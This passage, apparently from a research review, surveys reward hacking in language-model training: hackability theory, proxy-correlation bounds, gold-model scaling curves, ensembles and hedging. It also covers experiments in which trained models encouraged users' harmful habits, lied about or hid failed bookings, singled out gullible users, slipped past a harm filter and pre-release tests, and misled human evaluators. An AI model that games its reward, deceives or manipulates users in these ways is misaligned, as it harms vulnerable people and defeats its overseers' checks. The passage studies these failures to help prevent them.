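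Dependence between error and quality can also cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where quality is low. In this case, average quality falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter.

Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. A predicted probability of a heart is bounded, since it can't exceed 1. But the letter-writing model's score was also bounded. Its rare replies of pure praise scored 1.0, and heavy selection on the score removed nearly all the benefit.

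### When a proxy is hackable

These results all depend on the distribution of errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe whatever path the optimiser took. Write J for the average reward of a policy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

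J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the true reward.

Their main theorem is that, on any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, which for a chatbot can include the whole conversation so far. A set contains an open set if, for at least one of its policies, it also includes every policy with sufficiently similar probabilities. The set of all stationary policies qualifies, and so does the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best possible.

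Ranking models correctly by their average score is a much stronger requirement than ranking individual replies correctly. Suppose a useful letter has a benefit of 1, a passable letter 0.5 and no letter 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. The proxy ranks the replies correctly, but it favours a model that always writes passable letters, with an average score of 0.8 and an average benefit of 0.5, over a model that writes useful letters 70 per cent of the time and no letter otherwise, which averages 0.7 on both. Average reward is linear in the probabilities of the replies, so a proxy has to get the relative sizes of the differences between replies right as well as the order of the replies.

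A proxy counts as hackable if even one bad pair of policies exists, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other, so the theorem doesn't show that every proxy fails in practice. A score with normal errors like the one above is hackable in this sense, yet best-of-n selection on it improves quality at every step. The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high benefit, which optimisation does not favour. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of safety that places no limits on the policies or on the optimisation.

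For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some informative proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. In their example, a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards only one room is not, because it scores cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. A release gate that compares ten fixed models is also a finite case, so an unhackable proxy exists for it in principle, though the heart rate may not be one.

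### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition under which only the true reward passes is too strict to be useful. From their own definition, which asks only for a positive correlation r under a reference policy (usually the starting model), they derive a lower bound on the improvement. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

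true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new distribution P has moved from the reference distribution Q:

χ² = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1.

For best-of-16 it is 16²/31 − 1, or 7.26, by a formula in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1.77, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66 standard deviations. The actual gain with normal errors was 1.59. The bound is lower because it must hold for every kind of error that leaves the correlation at 0.9.

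*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives a tighter version:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The first term is 1.59, which is exactly the gain when errors are independent and normal. The second is the largest loss that the part of true reward uncorrelated with the proxy could cause, and subtracting it leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.70. By 64 draws, neither bound guarantees any gain. Quality still rises if the errors are normal, but it would fall under some other error distributions with the same correlation.

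To keep the guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training the model to maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Chi-squared reacts much more strongly than KL to replies that the reference model would almost never write. In the heavy-tailed example, the move from the first hack to the more extreme one cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.003 nats, but it raises χ² from 100,000 to 10 billion. Zhang and colleagues prove that a related family of penalties caps the rise in the proxy for many heavy-tailed rewards. They also show that best-of-n limits the rise by itself. It can multiply a reply's probability by at most n, so a one-in-a-billion reply remains extremely rare after best-of-16.

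Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring divergence over the situations a policy reaches, as well as the choices it makes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations reached improved on the reference policy, but penalising changes in the choices alone did not. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ over a long conversation, where small changes in each message can leave the user in a quite different situation.

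The chatbot experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with its standard deviation.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model, no further training | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

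Both penalties prevented the collapse. The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is weak, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not pick this way without the true reward. The larger reward model is itself only a stand-in, and the researchers avoided training on it because enough optimisation could hack it too.

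### Which assumptions a developer can check

A developer can estimate the correlation under the reference policy by having people carefully grade a sample of its replies, but the sample can miss rare errors. If one reply in 1,000 is badly overrated, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such replies. In the example with rare, large errors, the proxy would then look perfect. The estimate also applies only to the model that wrote the replies, so a team that starts each month's training from the last released model needs a new estimate every month.

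The tail of the errors is what matters, and measuring it requires knowing the true quality of the highest-scoring replies. A reward model can score millions of replies, but this only makes the tail of the scores easy to examine. Searching for high-scoring text can expose a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Developers can control the optimiser's reach most easily in best-of-n, where they choose n. For a trained model, they can estimate the divergence from a sample of replies, but the sample can miss rare hacks. If the model hacks its score once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times in ten. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable optimiser of an under-specified proxy causes catastrophe, while a sufficiently constrained one can do better than the status quo. The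 proof doesn't establish how much constraint a particular chatbot needs.

Distance from the starting model is also an unreliable guide to danger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a large move can be harmless if the score stays accurate along the way, and that a small move can reach a nearby flaw. The paper describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

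The assumption about whether errors depend on quality is the hardest to check. Grading the starting model's replies can show how errors and quality are related in those replies, but training may produce replies that the starting model almost never wrote, so the developer also has to grade the trained model's replies.

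## Experiments in which the true score is known

Tracking the quality of a model's replies through a whole training run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so researchers often use a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of replies, and the researchers train a smaller reward model on those labels. They then optimise a policy against the smaller model and record both models' scores throughout. This design gives every reply a known "true" score, including the strange replies that only a heavily optimised policy would write.

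### The curves of 2022

Most later experiments follow the set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model by OpenAI. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

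The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas then describe the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the earlier data.

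The formulas imply that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where errors cancel half of the gain that α alone would give. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. If a better reward model halves β, the peak best-of-n gain doubles and occurs at four times the KL divergence.

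Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for one size from the others. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it.

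A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that a stronger chatbot doesn't necessarily exploit a reward model sooner, although a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the highest-scoring of 10 replies under a small proxy was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado whose winds are full of sharp debris. The tornado reply had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48).

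Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall even in methods that have no separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024).

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

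gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K replies. The comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data provide no way to tell any other replies apart. The smaller of e^K and 2pM therefore limits the gain.

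To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. The two curves could be clearly told apart only with the two larger proxies. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the gold model's ranking, the fits fell to about 95 or 96 per cent.

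Under either curve, additional comparisons have steeply diminishing returns. Increasing their number from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent. Extra data also justifies a larger KL budget, but a tenfold increase adds only 2.3 nats.

The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they reverse. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, so optimising it too far wastes effort but does no harm. In practice, gold scores fall because trained reward models are not ideal estimators, especially for unusual replies. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, so their experiments leave out replies that the model would almost never write.

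### Training, selection and prompts

A developer can also optimise a score by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, which changes neither its parameters nor the way it selects replies. Wahi compares this with training and best-of-n in a calculation with five possible replies, all with known true scores. Wahi models training as a free reweighting of the five replies, and prompting as a limited shift in one direction. Each method is applied to two flawed proxies. One overrates two poor replies that the starting model rarely writes, and the other overrates a worthless reply that the starting model writes half the time.

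The table gives the average true score at the strongest setting of each method. The values 0.09 and 0.00 follow from the probabilities and scores that Wahi specifies.

| Method | Proxy that overrates rare replies | Proxy that overrates a common reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting, as in training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited shift, as in prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

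With the first proxy, training and selection both reached about 0.67 before declining. The limited shift kept most of its gain because it couldn't concentrate on the rare replies. With the second proxy, the same limit gave no protection, because the flaw could be exploited within that limit. Wahi concludes that no method is safer than the others in general.

The second flaw is also easier to detect than the first. Across the starting model's replies, the first proxy correlates with the true score at 0.93 and the second at −0.43, so grading a sample of ordinary replies would rule out the second proxy and strongly support the first. The example involves no actual language model, and the strongest settings are arbitrary, so its numbers can't be used to rank the methods for real chatbots.

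### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with replies of known quality. The score is mostly the share of prompts on which the reward model rates the right reply highest, so it measures validity on existing replies. Whether it also predicts the quality of a policy optimised against the reward model depends on the optimisation method.

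Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one right reply and three wrong ones. They also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, which is another way to know the true score. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

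The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 reward models. The policy started with an average task score of 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60, while very poor ones helped less. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy did much worse, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also did worse.

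Best-of-16 closely resembles the benchmark, since in both a reward model has to pick the best of a few ordinary replies. The benchmark can't test a reward model on the new replies that reinforcement learning produces. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so their results don't show any later decline. A developer without true scores couldn't pick checkpoints this way.

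Earlier papers had found similar problems with the first RewardBench. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce considerably different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, benchmark scores correlated negatively with the performance of the resulting policies. This may be because developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely for their own reward models than for other developers' models.

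*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward models' scores on three benchmarks of personal preferences and the performance of the resulting policies. For its own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 with best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. For the other two, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. All are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero.

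The clearest case comes from two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a reply. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model trained specially as a judge. The two models' scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The researchers then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

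Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for unsound reasons. For example, a judge might prefer a kind reply to a clumsy one only because the kind reply has bullet points. Training a model with that judge as the reward would then add bullet points without making the replies kinder. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

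This explanation is plausible, but two judges are too few to establish it. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that shared lineage matters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided which other reasons matched them. It had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of all the models tested, as expected for a model graded against its own answers.

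### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty got a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but not a measurably higher gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Stopping early can still prevent a collapse, as the KL penalty did in the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score gives no sign of when the gold score peaks. The penalty must be strong enough to prevent over-optimisation without also preventing real improvement.

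Collecting new judgements on the current policy's replies and retraining the reward model should allow longer training. If a developer does this in k rounds of equal length, and the constants in the reinforcement learning formula stay the same, the final gold score increases by βd log k. Taken literally, this means four rounds would quadruple the highest possible gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when there are too many rounds. New judgements also can't remove errors that the judges keep making.

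### Ensembles of reward models

A larger reward model is less prone to over-optimisation but takes much more compute to pretrain. Developers can use less compute by training an ensemble of several reward models and combining their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores differ. A poor reply then gets a high score only if every model scores it highly. In gold-model experiments, these ensembles reduced over-optimisation both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels wrong.

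An ensemble helps less the more errors its members share. In the earlier example, a single score that badly overrates one reply in 1,000 had a 63 per cent chance of overrating at least one of 1,000 draws. Using the lowest of five scores with that same error rate makes the chance negligible if their errors are independent. If a tenth of the errors are common to all five, the chance is still about 10 per cent, and it returns to 63 per cent with 10,000 draws.

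Members of an ensemble probably share some weaknesses, since they usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. Wahi points out that all the judges on a panel may favour long answers or familiar phrasing, and that repeated optimisation can find such a shared weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

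### Limits on each component of the reward

Many developers add up several scores, such as one for relevance and one for fluency. Raising each score may help up to some point and do harm beyond it. If the weights are fixed, a policy can keep raising whichever score is easiest to raise, long after higher values have stopped indicating better responses.

Constrained training sets a limit for each component of the reward and adjusts the components' weights during the run. As a component's score approaches its limit, its weight shrinks, so the policy gains more by improving the others. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this method in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) and found that it improved results on a separate evaluation in small dialogue experiments.

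A developer still needs some measure of the true outcome to find the limits, so the method has the same basic weakness as early stopping. The limits also depend on each other. If the relevance and fluency scores both increase with reply length, raising one pushes replies towards the region where the other fails, so limits found for each score separately will be too high when both scores are used.

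### Hedging in best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n replies at random, with each reply's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all replies are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always keeps the top scorer.

The letter-writing model from the first section, whose rare replies of useless praise score 1.0 against 0.8 for useful letters, shows why this helps. With 1,000 draws, the average benefit is roughly as follows:

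| λ | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.45 |
| No limit (ordinary best-of-n) | 0.37 |

At λ = 10, a reply of praise has about seven times the weight of a useful letter, but a typical batch contains about 600 useful letters and only one such reply. Poor letters score so low that the method almost never picks them.

Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their rule for choosing λ is to strengthen selection only while higher-scoring replies, among those the method currently selects, still tend to be better. Once the correlation between score and true quality in that group falls to zero, stronger selection no longer helps.

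They tested hedging with proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. The proxies scored 12,600 replies for each of 800 prompts. In the runs where ordinary best-of-n over-optimised, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak gold score and avoided the later fall. Where proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. In a more artificial test, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking for only the top 5 per cent of replies. Hedging still gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

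The rule requires true scores for a sample of replies. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest that a stronger, more expensive model could provide the scores. The setting would then be right for that model's judgement. It would also apply only to the chatbot and proxy in the sample, so a developer who changes either would need to calibrate again.

### Reward models that learn to hack

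A generative reward model is a language model, often trained by reinforcement learning, so it can exploit the reward used to train it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* when they rewarded such models for writing critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

They first tested several measures of how closely a model's critique resembles a human reviewer's, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as right or wrong. One measure was recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that also appear in the model's critique. With Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, recall agreed with 46 of the 49 labels, more than any other measure. But when the researchers used recall as the reward, the model learnt to write as many criticisms as it could, since some were bound to match. Its reward rose while its benchmark performance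 fell. Recall was the most valid measure in the offline test, but that test contained only critiques by models that were not being rewarded for recall.

Wang and colleagues switched to a measure that also counts the share of the model's points that match the human's, so irrelevant criticisms lower the score. This worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same criticisms. Its answers became extremely long and its reward for critiques rose, while its choices between replies became less accurate. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

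Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a second model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed. When they froze this model, its accuracy declined steadily as the reward model's writing changed, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new critiques. This is direct evidence that updating a proxy during training can help, provided the developer keeps a source of human judgements to update it with.

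The finished reward model also produced better chatbots, according to four AI judges, which are themselves proxies. On average, a policy trained against it won 52 per cent of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had learnt only from right and wrong choices, and lost 39 per cent.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold model's score counts as the truth only because the researchers define it that way. In the riddle about the sponge, the reply the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this reply 0.55 and the correct answer 0.48, so the gold curve shows the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

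Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to correlate with one another. Their gold model, proxies and policies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they probably shared some weaknesses. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different developers, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Neither experiment had people grade the optimised replies, which is the only way to find errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

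Shared errors make optimisation look safer than it is. Suppose that best-of-n follows the 2022 formula, with a gold score of d(α − βd), and that a flaw common to both models reduces the benefit to users by a further βd². The actual benefit is then d(α − 2βd), which peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. If a developer stopped at the gold peak, both scores would be well above their starting values, but the benefit to users would be back at zero.

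## Experiments that train dialogue models on signs of approval

In gold-model experiments, another model supplies the preference labels. Chatbot companies instead have data on what users wrote next, how they reacted and whether they stayed. Several laboratory studies have optimised replies for such signals, and a few also measured whether the replies helped the user.

### Reply length and mood in BlenderBot logs

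Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used public logs of 3.1 million user messages sent to BlenderBot, a research chatbot for social conversation, from August 2022 to January 2023. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a candidate reply, such as whether the user would write at least 20 words or sound joyful. The chatbot then generated 20 candidates for each reply and chose the one a classifier scored highest (best-of-20), which kept its KL divergence from the starting model within about 2 nats.

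Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled both sets of replies for unwanted traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the selected replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Predicted user response | Lead in votes | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
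| Any answer at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for replies that users answered at all gained no votes and produced the most controversial replies, possibly because provoked users keep talking. Selecting for long answers from users gained the most votes but also produced more unfriendly replies. Selecting for joy gained votes and halved the controversial replies. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

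All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per signal. At that sample size, the fall in controversial replies under the joy signal is probably real, the rise under the any-answer signal is borderline, and the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Pang and colleagues selected among replies from a fixed model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model repeatedly on ratings of its own latest conversations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and wrote four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

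| Setting | What happens | What the model learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

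Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. A second language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this second model was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for action advice because they found Llama too unrealistic in that setting.

In each round, the researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies with a good label more likely and replies with a bad label less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

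Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### How the model singles out vulnerable users

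In these first runs, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

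Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learnt to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why, suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by two points and lowers anyone else's by two. A model that treats all users alike can raise its average rating with harmful replies only if more than half of its users are gameable, but a model that can tell users apart can do so by giving those replies only to gameable users, however few there are.

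The average gain is only 0.04 points in this example, but selecting conversations by rank can magnify a small group's influence. If the top sixteenth of conversations comes from a single pool, and 2 per cent of users give the highest ratings, those users supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real reactions could also magnify a small group's influence because so few people leave them. If 2 per cent of users reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would leave 17 per cent of all reactions.

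In tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model also learnt to target gameable users when the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the openings were identical, so that the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

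Harmful behaviour is hard to detect in pre-release tests when a model directs it at particular users. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original model. The tests included no users with the traits that triggered the behaviour. To find it, a developer would have to examine the model's replies to the kinds of user it was trained on.

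### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies from public datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so those scores overstated the gain in safety.

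The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a low cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

The filter fell short in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learnt harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking help, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all. The filter model, GPT-4o-mini, often missed this, although its input included the failed bookings and an instruction that hiding an error was deception. The filter is itself a proxy for harm, and training produced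 harmful replies that pleased the user and passed the filter.

### Are simulated users easier to game than people?

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users, partly because the experiments could have harmed them. They concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and, in the action-advice setting, the harmful choice always turns out well for the user. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies.

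The 2 per cent result supports this argument, but the simulated minority rewarded harmful replies far more consistently than real people might. Real gameable users would also have to leave feedback often enough for the model to learn the pattern.

Other research gives reasons to distrust simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service-style tasks and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. A uniform shift would not change which conversations rank highest, so by itself it would matter little to a method like Williams and colleagues'. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) checked simulators against real purchases and found a more serious problem, which is that they were too agreeable mainly when playing customers who in reality did not buy. If simulators also fail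 to imitate the people who would dislike a manipulative reply, training on them will reward manipulation more than training on real users would.

A model can also learn the quirks of one user simulator. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose answers varied little quickly earned high rewards, but when GPT-4.1 played the user, the agent's performance rose and then fell. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a purpose-built simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user across all nine other user models tested, though those nine were also simulators. *UserRL* (2025) found that improvements from training on simulated users carried over to real users in certain evaluations.

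El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether approval from simulated people carries over to real ones. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. The simulated audience chose one trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Real people did so in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56 per cent. At least for this task, the simulated audience was not noticeably easier to persuade than real people.

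The evidence that training also made the messages more deceptive is mixed. The Llama model that people tested misrepresented the product in 2.28 per cent of pitches before training and 2.60 per cent after, a difference of about three pitches across the 1,024 products in the test set. In social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent with the same method, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

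Experiments with simulated users show what behaviour training can produce when some raters reward harmful replies. They can't establish how often this happens in products, because that depends on how many real users reward such replies, how often they leave feedback and how heavily the company trains on it. Cases such as Meta's character chatbots and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 are better evidence on that point.

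### Human evaluators who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had human evaluators judge trained models' answers to questions with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

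For reading, the researchers trained one model against a reward model that imitated earlier evaluators of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, slightly below the 0.63 between two people's judgements.

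| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated evaluators | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

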